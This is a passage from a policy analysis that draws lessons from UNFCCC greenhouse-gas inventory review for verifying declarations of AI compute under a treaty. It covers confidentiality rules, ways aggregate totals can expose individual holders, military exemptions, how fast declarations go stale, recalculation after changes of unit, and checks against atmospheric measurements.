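On a visit, the state can keep the documents and watch while the team reads them. The Paris version encourages this because it keeps secrets off the secretariat's computers. The team may write a summary of the discussion for the record if it leaves out anything confidential. The secretariat never automatically declassifies the documents it holds. If an outsider asks for one after 20 years, the secretariat must first get the state's consent.

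A reviewer who breaks the Paris rules immediately loses access, must leave the team and may not join another. The secretariat must also warn reviewers that they are personally liable for leaks. Reviewers have no legal immunity for their work unless the state under review grants it. The lack of immunity matters little to an expert on nylon factories, but a compute reviewer who disclosed a secret figure might be prosecuted for espionage. A compute treaty should grant reviewers immunity from the courts of the state under review and require their own countries to punish leaks.

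### What states have withheld

The secretariat surveyed how Parties kept inventory data confidential before they adopted the code. UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003) found that only 13 Annex I Parties had claimed confidentiality or merged data to protect it between 2000 and 2002. The table shows where they did so, and a Party can appear in more than one row.

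| Source of emissions | States |
|---|---|
| Chemicals, such as ammonia and adipic acid | 6 |
| Metals, such as aluminium and steel | 6 |
| Use of fluorinated gases, including in chipmaking | 5 |
| Minerals, such as cement and glass | 2 |
| Production of the refrigerant HCFC-22 | 1 |
| Leaks from coal and other solid fuels | 2 |
| National fuel supply (the reference approach) | 1 |
| Fuel used as a raw material | 1 |

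Industrial processes account for 20 of the 24 entries. The only motive the survey gives is that states wanted to avoid revealing individual data points. The UNFCCC secretariat's earlier paper, *Treatment of confidential information by international treaty bodies and organizations* (2002), explains why these industries stand out. Their figures often come from measurements at single plants, and the fewer plants a country has, the harder it is to hide one plant's figure in a total.

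The 2002 paper also predicted that military information would be sensitive at every stage of an inventory, but the survey has no military row. States may have counted military fuel with other fuel. Some states were willing to show reviewers their confidential data during a visit. The secretariat thought confidentiality claims might increase once states could rely on a code, but would remain a small part of the whole.

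### When Kyoto reviewers were refused access

The Kyoto Protocol was stricter. A state could call data confidential, but once the review team promised to protect the data, the state had to submit enough for the team to check its methods. The state could do this in any way its own law allowed, so the requirement was open to dispute.

Under decision 25/CMP.1, a team that still did not get access was to list in its published report the information it had requested but not seen. Reviewers could normally adjust figures only for the latest year. But according to the UNFCCC, if a later team saw the data and found a fault, it could recommend adjusting every year for which the state had refused access. The parties also ruled out desk reviews for the inventory covering the last year of the limits, so each state would have at least one review in which it was expected to give reviewers access to its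 files.

Suppose a country had one aluminium smelter and reported that it emitted 100,000 tonnes a year in 2008, 2009 and 2010. The country withheld the smelter's records from the first two reviews and showed them at the third. The reviewers found that the method was wrong and that 130,000 tonnes was a better estimate for each year. They could add 30,000 tonnes to each of the three years, or 90,000 in total, before applying the usual conservativeness factor. Without the special rule, they could have corrected only 2010, and the country would have gained 60,000 tonnes by delaying.

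The rule had a gap, because only the adjustment for the latest year affected a state's right to trade.

Under Kyoto, a correction made two years late was still useful because each limit applied to total emissions over five years. In two years, the owner of a hidden cluster could finish training a model, and old records would be hard to check because the chips might have moved several times. A compute treaty could use the rule to set fees and voting shares, but for a cap on compute it would need a deadline of weeks. After the deadline, the high estimate would apply, as at other disputed sites.

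### How other treaties keep secrets

In its 2002 paper, the secretariat compared seven treaties, organisations and laws. Only one, the Chemical Weapons Convention, concerns arms control. Under that convention, either a member state or the head of the convention's own secretariat can classify information as confidential, and the staff must assess every document they receive. Each job description specifies which secrets the holder of the post may see. A special unit supervises the system, and the head of the convention's secretariat reports on it to the members every year.

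Staff who leak can lose their jobs, which deters them more than the climate code's threat of a ban from reviewing deters volunteers who already have other work. This is another reason for a compute treaty to employ permanent reviewers. But the convention prohibits the weapons it covers, so its members have no lawful arsenal to keep secret. A compute treaty would probably allow military clusters, and governments would want to keep details of them secret for as long as the clusters existed.

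When the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged site coordinates under START I, each had secrets at stake. A multinational review team lacks this mutual risk, because a reviewer's home state may have nothing to lose if the figures leak.

Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing another arms-control practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check the design of nuclear facilities. Similar checks could ensure that a data centre has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips. However, an operator would have to hand over floor plans that would also help a saboteur.

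The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a model for publishing totals. Members report how much of each controlled chemical they produce and can ask for secrecy without giving a reason. The secretariat then publishes sums of at least three data points. With only two, each producer could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Members may see one another's confidential figures if they promise in writing to protect them, but by 2002 none had asked to.

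Since 1976 the chemical companies have also reported their production and sales to independent accountants, who compile totals without revealing any one company's figures. Chip makers could do the same with their sales, which would help reviewers check the world's total. But Nvidia is so much larger than most of its competitors that the total would largely reveal its sales.

### When a total exposes one company

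A rule of three data points works when the contributors are of similar size. Suppose the three German producers make 40,000, 35,000 and 25,000 tonnes of adipic acid (invented figures). If the agency published the total of 100,000, the second-largest company could subtract its own 35,000 and conclude that the largest makes at most 65,000. That limit is more than 60 per cent above the largest company's actual output, so the output stays fairly well hidden.

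In general, if T is the total and x₁ and x₂ are the two largest contributions, the second-largest company's upper limit for its rival is too high by

error = (T − x₁ − x₂) ÷ x₁

Suppose the 150,000 H100-equivalents of the invented country belong to ten companies. The largest holds 110,000, the second 30,000 and the other eight 10,000 between them. Although the total combines ten figures, the second company can subtract its own 30,000 and learn that the largest has at most 120,000, which is only 9 per cent too high (10,000 ÷ 110,000). If it also knows roughly what the small companies own, it can make a closer estimate.

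Statistics offices call this test the p per cent rule, and withhold a total if the error is below a chosen percentage. At a threshold of 10 per cent, an office would have to withhold this country's entire compute total. An inventory agency rarely has to withhold a national total, since a smelter whose emissions are secret accounts for only a small part of the published figure.

The letter C would not protect a military figure on its own either. If a state published a total of 150,000, gave 120,000 for companies and 10,000 for universities, and entered C for its armed forces, any reader could work out that the forces had 20,000. The state would have to merge the military figure with another one. The university figure would be a poor choice, because universities usually announce their clusters and readers could subtract those too.

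Changes over time reveal more. If the total rises from 150,000 to 250,000 in a quarter when only one large data centre opened, anyone can estimate that centre's size. Frequent updates make a compute declaration useful, but they also make it harder to keep such details secret.

Rival governments would value compute figures much more than they value the industrial secrets in greenhouse gas inventories. The output of a nylon plant might interest a competitor, but the reviewer's own government would want to know the size of a foreign military cluster. A reviewer could remember that number even if the climate code kept them from copying any documents.

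### What is already public

Much commercial capacity is already publicly known, so secrecy would protect less than these examples suggest. Cloud companies announce large data centres to investors and customers, and outsiders can see the buildings in satellite images. Baker and colleagues add that hidden data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could help to reveal them.

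Openness also benefits the states that declare. A government that has to guess its rival's capacity may plan for the worst. Epoch AI's highest estimate for the Amazon site in Mississippi was more than twice its lowest, and a cautious rival would prepare for the highest. A reliable declaration would remove a reason for that rival to build more.

Published figures also let others catch mistakes. New Zealand and Canada argued in 2002 that protecting secrets had to be balanced against other states' need to assess the data behind a review team's conclusions. They wanted the secretariat to find ways to publish as much as possible, for example as totals. If a treaty's members could read only the reviewers' verdict, they would have to take it entirely on trust.

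A compute treaty could limit the use of C with a test from the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. According to the 2002 paper, that agreement treats information as confidential only if it is not readily available to people in the field, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Under this test, a company that had told its shareholders how many chips it had in Texas could not ask the government to enter C for them.

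A complete register would reveal much more than a collection of press releases. Companies tend to announce what they plan to build and seldom say how much of it is working. The MIRI draft calls for serial numbers and the connections between chips, from which an expert could judge what size of model a company was able to train. It would be reasonable to publish the location, owner and approximate capacity of large commercial sites, and to show the details only to reviewers.

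### Ranges, reading rooms and restricted reports

The simplest way to protect a total is to publish a range. If the invented country declared "100,000 to 200,000" instead of 150,000, the second-largest company would learn only that the others together held between 70,000 and 170,000.

Ranges are of little use for calculating shares, however. If ratifying states have 400,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents and all others have 300,000 to 500,000, the ratifiers' share could be anywhere from 44 to 67 per cent. Outsiders could not tell whether it had reached a threshold of 55 per cent. The treaty body could do the calculation with the exact figures and announce only the result, but a state on the losing side would have to trust that result without being able to check it.

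A range also reveals a lot when the total moves out of it. If the country's stock grows by about 10,000 every 90 days, the first update to report the next range shows that the total has passed 200,000 and is probably below 210,000. Publishing once a year would increase this uncertainty to about 40,000.

**Cleared reviewers.** The host state could vet the people who see its exact figures, but if it could reject anyone, it might reject every reviewer from a rival country. A treaty could limit how many people the host can reject. For example, the treaty body might propose ten names, including four from the rival's side, and let the host strike out three, so at least one reviewer from the rival's side would always remain. Vetting would take months and further shrink the already small pool of compute experts.

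Reading rooms would work much as they do in climate review, with reviewers reading the register at a secure site in the host country, without phones or copies. The drawback is that climate reviewers draft their report in the two months after the review week, when they can no longer consult documents that the state has kept. A compute team could leave its notes at the site in a safe with one lock controlled by the host and another by the treaty body, and return there to finish the report.

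The climate code keeps all confidential facts out of review reports, which is tolerable when they concern one smelter. But a compute report without any sensitive facts might contain almost no information. Reviewers could write a public version stating whether the chip balance closed to within 5 per cent, and a full version that only member governments could read. With 40 members, though, 40 governments would have to keep the full version secret, and the source of a leak would be hard to find. Keeping numbered copies in a reading room at the treaty body's headquarters would be safer than sending the file to every government.

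Scher and Thiergart expect ideas from cryptography to help with verification. A simple one is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The state takes its entry for each site, attaches a long random number and runs the result through a standard function that produces a short code. Changing the entry would change the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the entry. Without the random number, outsiders could try likely entries until one matched. The state publishes all the codes. Inspectors later pick a few at random, and the state gives them the entries behind those codes and access to the sites.

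If a state made a cryptographic commitment to each entry in its list of sites, inspectors would see only the entries they picked, and the state could not rewrite the rest after learning which sites they wanted to visit. The state could hide how many sites it has by adding dummy entries for sites with no chips. Commitments would also make later corrections like Kyoto's more practical, since the state could not alter the old figures. Commitments can't show that the list is complete, so reviewers would still need the chip balance.

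Scher and Thiergart also propose that AI systems examine sensitive records and report only whether the records comply. They say this idea is under-explored and depends on how AI's abilities and safety develop. Both sides would have to trust the same system and the computer it ran on, and neither would accept one that the other had built alone.

### Military compute

Governments would probably ask for military compute to be exempt. This exemption would be the easiest rule to negotiate and the most damaging to the rest of the review. If reviewers asked the invented country about its missing 15,000 H100-equivalents, it could answer that they were on a military base, and nobody could check. Companies could also do commercial work on exempt chips by renting them from the armed forces.

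A limited exemption would do less harm. If it were capped at 5 per cent of the declared total, or 7,500 H100-equivalents in this case, it could cover only half the gap, and the state would still have to explain the rest. But countries with large armed forces would reject a low limit, and a high one would let them hide enough chips to matter.

The treaty could instead require states to declare one figure for all military compute, which only reviewers would see. Inspectors could check this figure without entering a base. All chips for the armed forces would pass through a single depot, where inspectors would record their models and serial numbers. Each chip would then count towards the figure until inspectors saw it leave service. If 25,000 H100-equivalents passed through the depot and 5,000 later came back to be scrapped, the figure would be 20,000, wherever the armed forces kept the remaining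 chips.

The state would gain nothing under a cap by secretly moving these chips to a company, because they would still count toward its total. The state would reveal how much military compute it had, but not where that compute was or what it was used for. Smuggled or secretly manufactured chips could bypass the depot, so reviewers would still have to compare the depot's records with those of the chip makers.

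Shared buildings would cause the most trouble. Scher and Thiergart encourage states to build AI data centres away from sensitive military installations and separately from other data centres, so that close monitoring exposes less. This costs little if governments plan for it before construction. If a commercial data centre already rents a few halls to the armed forces, the state would have to move the military chips out or let inspectors walk past them.

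## Keeping declarations current while hardware changes

An inspector's count starts going out of date as soon as the visit ends. Emissions reviewers can mostly ignore this because a country's emissions change little from year to year, but it matters more for compute declarations because the world's stock of AI chips more than doubles in a year.

### How old the figures are

The inventories due on 15 April 2025 covered emissions up to the end of 2023, so their latest figures were already fifteen and a half months old. The UNFCCC secretariat published its simplified reviews between 10 June and 5 August, when the figures were 17 to 19 months old. If a full review takes a year, the figures are nearly 28 months old when it ends. They reach that age even without a review, because each inventory remains the latest one until the following April.

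If a stock grows by a factor of g each year, then after L months it has grown by a factor of

growth = g^(L/12)

The latest estimate of g for world AI compute is 2.6, from a November 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Growth used to be faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025, and in January 2026 Epoch AI put the average since 2022 at 3.3. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also gives 3.3, but its wording is so close to Epoch's that it probably uses the same data.

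The slowdown is likely to last for a while. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. When most capacity is recent, the total grows at close to the same rate as the additions, so an annual growth factor of 2.6 is a better guide than 3.3. The table shows both. For comparison, the emissions of industrialised countries other than the United States fell by an average of 1.1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2024.

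| Age of the figure | Change in emissions since | Growth in compute if g = 2.6 | Growth in compute if g = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −0.3% | ×1.27 | ×1.35 |
| 15 months | −1.4% | ×3.30 | ×4.45 |
| 28 months | −2.5% | ×9.30 | ×16.2 |

At the slower rate, a declaration 28 months old would show about a ninth of the current stock. Compute at that rate grows by 27 per cent in three months, a bigger change than the pandemic caused in Spain's annual road transport emissions.

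How much an outdated declaration matters depends on how the figure is used under the treaty. If it is used to enforce a cap, the whole error counts. A state with a cap of 200,000 H100-equivalents could truthfully declare 150,000 for a date 15 months ago and have 495,000 today.

Shares of world compute would stay more accurate, since they remain correct as long as every state's compute grows at the same rate. But suppose State A holds 40 per cent of world compute and its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, while the other states hold 60 per cent and theirs grows 2.2-fold. After 15 months State A has 52.5 per cent, but its declared share is still 40 per cent.

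The American declaration would need to be the most up to date. Epoch estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If American capacity grows at the global rate, the United States adds nearly twice China's stock every three months.

The figure for a given day also depends on whether it includes chips that aren't running. According to Epoch AI, buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. In a slow-growing industry, the share of equipment waiting for installation would be negligible.

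### Rules that change once a decade

Inventory methods change much more slowly than chips do. The IPCC revised its Guidelines in 1996 and published a new edition in 2006, but industrialised states did not have to use the 2006 edition until their 2015 inventories. The 2019 Refinement, which contains the newer electronics chapter, is still voluntary. In January 2024 the IPCC agreed to write two more methodology reports by 2027, one on short-lived pollutants such as soot and one on capturing and removing carbon dioxide.

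The nine years between the 2006 IPCC guidelines and their compulsory use did little damage, because a coal boiler burned coal in much the same way in 2015 as in 2006. Agencies also needed time to collect new data, and the secretariat had to update its review software. In 2014 the Conference of the Parties expected the software changes to take the next two review cycles, according to the UNFCCC.

Nine years would be far too long for chips, because a new generation arrives about every two years and four would pass while states waited for the rules to take effect. Epoch AI dates the first shipments of Nvidia's A100 to June 2020, of the H100 to late 2022 and of the B200, from the Blackwell generation, to late 2024. It also reports that the next generation, Rubin, had recently started shipping as of autumn 2026.

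Buyers switch to a new generation even faster. Blackwell chips brought in about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70 per cent of its revenue from computing hardware in the following quarter. Epoch AI found that an upgraded version, the B300, first shipped in mid-2025 and soon provided most of the computing capacity Nvidia sold. If a treaty updated its conversion factors once a year, and one update came just before the B300 shipped, the declared totals would leave out most of Nvidia's new capacity for twelve months.

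New number formats cause a further problem because they change the rating of some chips and not others. Nvidia introduced fast 8-bit floating-point arithmetic with the H100 and 4-bit with Blackwell. Epoch AI bases its unit on 8-bit operations because it understands that developers now widely use them to run models and that the major laboratories also train with them. By that measure, a B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s. If the treaty later rated each chip by its fastest format, a B300 would count as about 7.5 H100s, and the compute a state declared for its B300s would triple without it buying any more chips.

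### Redoing the earlier years

When an agency changes a method, it has to recalculate every earlier year with the new one. Otherwise the series would show changes that never happened. Suppose a country emits 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane every year. Its total is 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent with the global warming potentials in the IPCC's fourth report, and 108 million with those in the fifth. If the agency applied the newer potentials only to the latest year, emissions would appear to have risen by 2.9 per cent.

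States kept using old global warming potentials for years. The IPCC updated the values in 2001, but the 2002 reporting rules still required those from its second report, published in the 1990s, so that new totals would be consistent with older ones, as the American reference table *Global Warming Potentials (GWP)* explains. States skipped the 2001 values and switched to those from the fourth report, published in 2007, in their 2015 inventories.

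That switch had a small effect on totals. UNFCCC's *Impact of the choice of GWP in GHG emissions* (2010) estimated that it would raise total emissions for industrialised states in the Kyoto Protocol by 2.3 per cent, evidently in 1990, though the slide has "1900". IPCC's *Cross-Chapter Box 11. Figure 1* gives a similar figure of 2 to 3 per cent for emissions in 2030 under scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 or 2°C. But 2.3 per cent is about two years of the average decline in emissions, so agencies had to recalculate the earlier years too.

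The United States faced the same change in a programme that collects emissions reports from individual factories and power stations. EPA's *What are the global warming potentials (GWPs) used in publication* explains that the agency published recalculated totals for the years before 2013 but left the facilities' original filings unchanged. A compute treaty should also publish recalculated totals and keep the original filings, because they are evidence of what a state declared at the time.

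A change of unit could alter a compute series much more. The table uses two units to express Epoch AI's sales estimates for three chips in the first quarter of 2023. Figures are rounded.

| Chip | Number sold | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 56,500 | 56,500 | 56,500 |
| Nvidia A100 | 58,800 | 18,500 | 18,500 |
| Google TPU v4 | 119,000 | 33,100 | 16,500 |
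| Total | 234,300 | 108,100 | 91,500 |

Switching to 8 bits lowers the total by 15 per cent, entirely because Google's chip is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. A year later the A100 and the TPU v4 had dropped out of Epoch's estimates, and Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s, which compute at the same speed as each other. Measured in the new unit, sales therefore grew sixfold, but an analyst who forgets to convert the 2023 figure to that unit would find only fivefold growth.

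This recalculation takes minutes because Epoch recorded the number of chips of each model. A state that had filed only a total could not do it. To recalculate a compute series, the treaty body would need the chip counts for every past reference date, including counts for sites that have since closed, and a rule for old chips that cannot use the new number format. With these, it could recalculate every state's series itself and send each government the result to check.

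Changes of method are harder, because the data for the new method may not exist for earlier years. The IPCC Guidelines allow an agency to use a period for which it has both methods:

revised old estimate = old estimate × (result of new method ÷ result of old method)

For the invented country in the ladder of tiers, the power method gave 90,000 H100-equivalents, while inspectors put the figure at 150,000. If the power method had given 40,000 a year earlier, the formula would raise this to about 67,000. However, the formula assumes that the power method was wrong by the same proportion in both years. Newer chips do more computing per kilowatt, so the method would probably have understated the older stock by less, and the formula would overcorrect. The agency would do better to look for old delivery records.

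Better data can also require a revision. When Epoch replaced its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips with the company's own figure, it removed about 740,000 H100-equivalents from its count, nearly 4 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025.

A revision of that size could reverse the result of a vote or a ratification count. Suppose a treaty takes effect when its ratifiers hold 55 per cent of declared compute. Measured by 16-bit speed, ratifiers have 600,000 H100-equivalents, including 100,000 in TPU v4s, and other states have 480,000, all in Nvidia chips. The ratifiers' share is 55.6 per cent, so the treaty takes effect. Two years later the treaty body switches to 8-bit speed, and the TPU v4s count for half as many H100-equivalents. The ratifiers' recalculated share for the original date is 53.4 per cent, which is below the threshold.

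By then members may have opened their data centres to inspectors, paid fees and cancelled chip orders, none of which they could undo. If any recalculation could stop the treaty from applying, a member that regretted joining would also have a reason to campaign for a new unit.

Kyoto's negotiators foresaw a similar problem. Article 5 of the Protocol allowed the parties to revise the global warming potentials, but any revision applied only to limits adopted afterwards. Parties to a compute treaty could likewise freeze the figures used to determine its entry into force, along with the conversion factors in use at the time, and keep a separate series that they recalculate when necessary. If a state lied in its original declaration, the other parties could penalise it without recalculating whether the conditions for entry into force had been met.

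### Fresher figures and what they cost reviewers

A fixed reference date is the easiest remedy. Without one, two states with equal and growing stocks could declare very different amounts. If the first counted 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of March and the second counted at the end of June, the second would declare 127,000, or 56 per cent of their combined declared total. A common date adds no declarations, but they would all arrive at once, so the treaty body would need enough staff for the busiest weeks. Owners who knew the date could also move chips out of the country just before it. To prevent this, the treaty body could choose a random day from the previous quarter, but operators would then have to keep daily records.

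Quarterly filing would do the most to keep figures current. If declarations were due 30 days after each quarter ended, each would be one month old on arrival and four months old when the next replaced it, by which time compute would have grown by 37 per cent. Forty treaty members would file 160 declarations a year. The climate secretariat's timetable for simplified review allows 14 weeks after filing, which is longer than a quarter, so reviewers on that timetable would start each round before finishing the last.

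Software could check compute declarations every quarter if states had two weeks to reply instead of four. Australia filed its greenhouse gas inventory on 30 May 2025 and Türkiye on 2 June, and the secretariat published both final reviews on 7 July. Most of those five weeks were spent waiting for the countries' comments. There are too few expert reviewers to keep a quarterly pace, so they would have to examine one quarter's declaration in depth and sample the others. Small holders of compute could file once a year, since their growth would hardly affect the world total.

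Even quarterly declarations can miss a sudden build-up. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. The whole expansion could have happened between two annual declarations.

States could instead give notice of large purchases and new sites. Reviewers would not need to follow many places, because compute is concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 per cent of the world total with 86 sites. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year from 20 million H100-equivalents, it would add 32 million. Requiring notice of every purchase of at least 10,000 would then produce at most 3,200 notices, and a threshold of 100,000 at most 320. Somebody would have to follow up each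 notice, since companies cancel and delay orders. Reviewers should also leave announced chips out of the declared stock until they arrive, or they would repeat the mistake in the old table of chip factories.

A standing technical body could keep the conversion factors up to date. The list would be short, as Epoch's hardware database covers just over 180 accelerators from the deep-learning era. Engineers would need to test each new model rather than rely on the manufacturer's figures, but a small laboratory could probably manage that. The body should be free to add a factor for a new chip within weeks. Changing an existing chip's factor would mean recalculating the declaration of everyone who owns that chip, so members would want to approve such changes, perhaps once a year. Under the climate rules of 2014, a group of lead reviewers reassesses the secretariat's standard data comparisons every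 five years, a period that would span two or three generations of chips.

The treaty could also use declared figures immediately and let reviewers correct them later. A state that declares 150,000 H100-equivalents and pays a fee of $10 for each would owe another $150,000 if reviewers found 165,000. As with withheld data, the corrections would come too late to enforce a cap. Late review also takes more work, because reviewers have to use serial numbers, delivery notes and camera footage to work out what hardware was in a hall months earlier.

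### Progress that a chip count misses

A tonne of methane warms the climate about as much next year as this year, but an H100 becomes more useful as it ages, at least for a while, because developers find ways to get better results from the same computing. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, though some of that fall comes from cheaper chips rather than better algorithms. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The two models may not perform equally on other tasks, but the smaller one needs far less hardware to run.

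A unit based on speed also misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew nearly twice as much as its capacity for 8-bit operations.

Suppose a country keeps 150,000 H100-equivalents for three years, while better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result each year (an invented rate). After three years, its chips could do what 1.2 million could have done at the start, but the country would still correctly declare 150,000. Recalculating earlier declarations would not show this increase, because those figures were also correct.

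The treaty would have to lower its limits. Scher and colleagues foresee that the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents might have to fall to eight. But faster chips already make a fixed limit stricter for owners, because fewer chips are needed to reach it. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so seven of them reach the present limit and four would reach the lower one. Each reduction would cover more small owners, all of whom the treaty body would have to find and check.

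## Judging whether review makes the figures better

Checking declarations takes money and scarce experts, so the members of a compute treaty would want to know whether it improves the figures. Improvement could mean that states follow the reporting rules more closely, that their totals change, or that the totals become more accurate. Review of greenhouse gas inventories seems to have helped states follow the rules but had little visible effect on their totals. Reviewers do not test whether the totals are accurate, but atmospheric scientists can do so for some gases.

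### Better reports, similar totals

Hanle and three colleagues, all veterans of inventory work, write that they have seen review directly lead to material improvements in states' reports. One of the four, Pulles, had already looked for such improvements in the data. In *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (2016), he concluded that inventories had become more transparent, consistent and complete. His evidence, that the written reports kept getting longer, is weak because an agency can satisfy a reviewer by adding pages without changing any figures.

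He tested the totals more rigorously. Industrialised states estimated their 2008 emissions five times, in the inventories due from 2010 to 2014, and Pulles calculated the spread of each state's five estimates. Excluding land use, the spread was no larger than the uncertainty states reported, which is generally 3 to 8 per cent for a national total. Most revisions to individual sectors were between 0.03 and 3 per cent, and about as many went up as down. Pulles concluded that the later estimates did not differ significantly from the earlier ones.

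Pulles also estimated how much work review takes, using a questionnaire answered by 46 of about 200 reviewers and secretariat staff. Reviewing one state took about 150 working days when the review was held in that country, or 83 when it was centralised. The yearly total for some 40 states was about 4,000 days. He likened this to using a sledgehammer to crack a nut, though he thought review also gave states confidence in each other's figures and deterred cheating.

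His test could have missed real improvements. Suppose a country reports 99 million tonnes, and reviewers find that it left out a cement works emitting 1 million. Correcting the total to 100 million changes it by much less than an uncertainty of 5 per cent, but the new total is clearly better, because the cement works exists however uncertain the rest of the inventory is.

Teams had been reviewing individual inventories since 2000, so countries may have corrected the largest mistakes before Pulles's data began. He avoided earlier inventories because the review process was still developing. On the other hand, his results probably overstate how much foreign reviewers changed. He assumed that revisions were largely responses to review, including countries' own internal reviews, but agencies also revise their figures when they get new data.

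Small revisions can also matter more for a trend than for a single year. The 2026 revisions in *UK greenhouse gas emissions statistics* lower the total for 1990 by 17.3 million tonnes (2.1 per cent) and raise a recent year's by 0.65 million. Most of the 1990 change comes from a new way of estimating how much rubbish went to landfill before records began. Together, the revisions to the two years take 18 million tonnes off Britain's reported reduction. Canada's latest revisions have the opposite effect. According to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Executive summary of the report* (2026), they raise the 2005 total by 4.3 million tonnes and lower the 2023 total by 7 million, which adds 11.3 million to the reported reduction.

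Revisions alone cannot show what would have happened without review. All industrialised states are subject to it, so there is no similar group of unreviewed states to compare them with. Review may also improve the figures before it starts, if an agency takes more care because it expects questions, but later revisions would not show that effect.

The backlog of reviews under the Paris Agreement offers a partial substitute. Once the second reports arrive, researchers could compare states that had already received recommendations with those still waiting for a first review. However, states that filed late probably waited longest and may have had weaker agencies to begin with.

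### Would another team find the same faults?

Land use shows most clearly that reviewers' approval does not guarantee a sound figure. Pulles found that Australia, Austria, Denmark, Germany and Switzerland had each reported their land as a net source of emissions for a given year in some inventories and as a net absorber for the same year in others. Successive review teams accepted these reversals. He suspected that the IPCC's guidance on land use was unclear or that experts interpreted it differently. He thought that if the cause was real scientific uncertainty, it might be wise to leave land use out of reporting.

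The secretariat tries to keep reviews consistent. Its staff spend about twice as long finalising reports as preparing for reviews, and part of that time goes to quality checks meant to ensure all states are treated alike. The UNFCCC says the lead reviewers' annual report also includes suggestions for making reviews more consistent. Neither practice measures how often two teams would disagree.

A compute treaty could measure this by giving the same declaration to two teams that do not communicate. The overlap between their findings would also indicate how many faults both had missed:

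estimated number of faults = (faults found by A × faults found by B) ÷ faults found by both

Suppose Team A finds 20 faults, Team B finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Team B found half of the faults on Team A's list, so its 15 faults are probably about half of all faults, which puts the total at about 30. The teams found 25 different faults between them, so they probably missed about five. This estimate would be too low if some faults were easy for both teams to find and others were hard for both, as would happen if the state had deliberately hidden some chips.

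### Working out emissions from the air

Atmospheric scientists can estimate a country's emissions without using its inventory. Monitoring stations measure the concentration of a gas, and a weather model calculates where the air came from. For one widely used model, scientists release 20,000 virtual particles at each station every hour and trace them backwards for up to 30 days. This shows how strongly emissions from each region affect each station:

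concentration = background + sum of (sensitivity × emissions) for all regions

The background is the concentration in clean air, such as the Atlantic air that reaches Mace Head on the west coast of Ireland. An inversion calculates the emissions that would produce the measured concentrations.

A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Two regions, A and B, affect two stations. The first station measures 17 units above the background and the second measures 7:

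0.4A + 0.1B = 17

0.1A + 0.3B = 7

The only solution is A = 40 and B = 10. If the inventory gave 25 for each region, its total of 50 would be right, but the stations would have measured 12.5 and 10 if the regional figures were also right. Measurements can therefore show that an inventory has put emissions in the wrong place even when its total is correct.

Real inversions have hundreds of regions and imperfect measurements, so many different maps of emissions could fit the data. Scientists start from a prior estimate, often taken from a global database, and look for the map that makes this sum as small as possible:

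sum of (measured − modelled concentration)² ÷ (measurement and model uncertainty)² + sum of (emissions − prior estimate)² ÷ (prior uncertainty)²

The first part penalises a map that does not match the measurements, and the second penalises one that strays far from the prior estimate. The result therefore depends partly on the prior estimate, especially where there are few stations. Emissions from small neighbouring countries are also hard to tell apart. Inversions work best for gases with few natural sources, such as hydrofluorocarbon (HFC) refrigerants. Carbon dioxide is harder because plants and soils also absorb and release it.

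### Where inventories and the air agree and disagree

*European HFC emissions evaluated with multiple atmospheric inverse models* (De Longueville, Melo and colleagues, 2026) used measurements from eleven stations, three inversion systems and two weather-driven transport models. The table compares the results from one of the transport models with the inventories, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The ranges cover roughly the middle 68 per cent of likely values.

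| Emissions | Year | Inventory | Estimate from the air |
|---|---|---|---|
| HFC-134a, United Kingdom | 2016 | 4.2 | 4.1 ± 0.4 |
| HFC-134a, United Kingdom | 2023 | 2.7 | 2.7 ± 0.3 |
| All HFCs, north-western Europe | 2016 | 45.2 | 39.7 ± 3.4 |
| All HFCs, north-western Europe | 2023 | 25.7 | 28.8 ± 1.6 |

Britain's reported figures for HFC-134a, a refrigerant used mainly in car air conditioning, now match atmospheric estimates almost perfectly. But an earlier study cited by De Longueville and colleagues found that the inventory Britain filed in 2020 was 54 per cent higher than the atmospheric estimate for 2009 to 2018. Expert teams had been reviewing British inventories for most of two decades by then. Britain has since adopted a better model of how refrigeration equipment is sold and refilled, and lowered its figures.

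The atmospheric evidence may have prompted this change, since scientists had published the mismatch as early as 2016. But if the agency chose its new model partly because it fitted the measurements, the later agreement is a less independent test than it looks.

For the region as a whole, HFC emissions fell by 43 per cent between 2016 and 2023 according to the inventories, but by only 28 per cent according to the atmospheric estimate. The inventories were probably too high in 2016, mainly in France and Germany. Whether they were too low in 2023 depends on the transport model, because the estimate from the other model, 25.4 million tonnes, agrees with the inventories.

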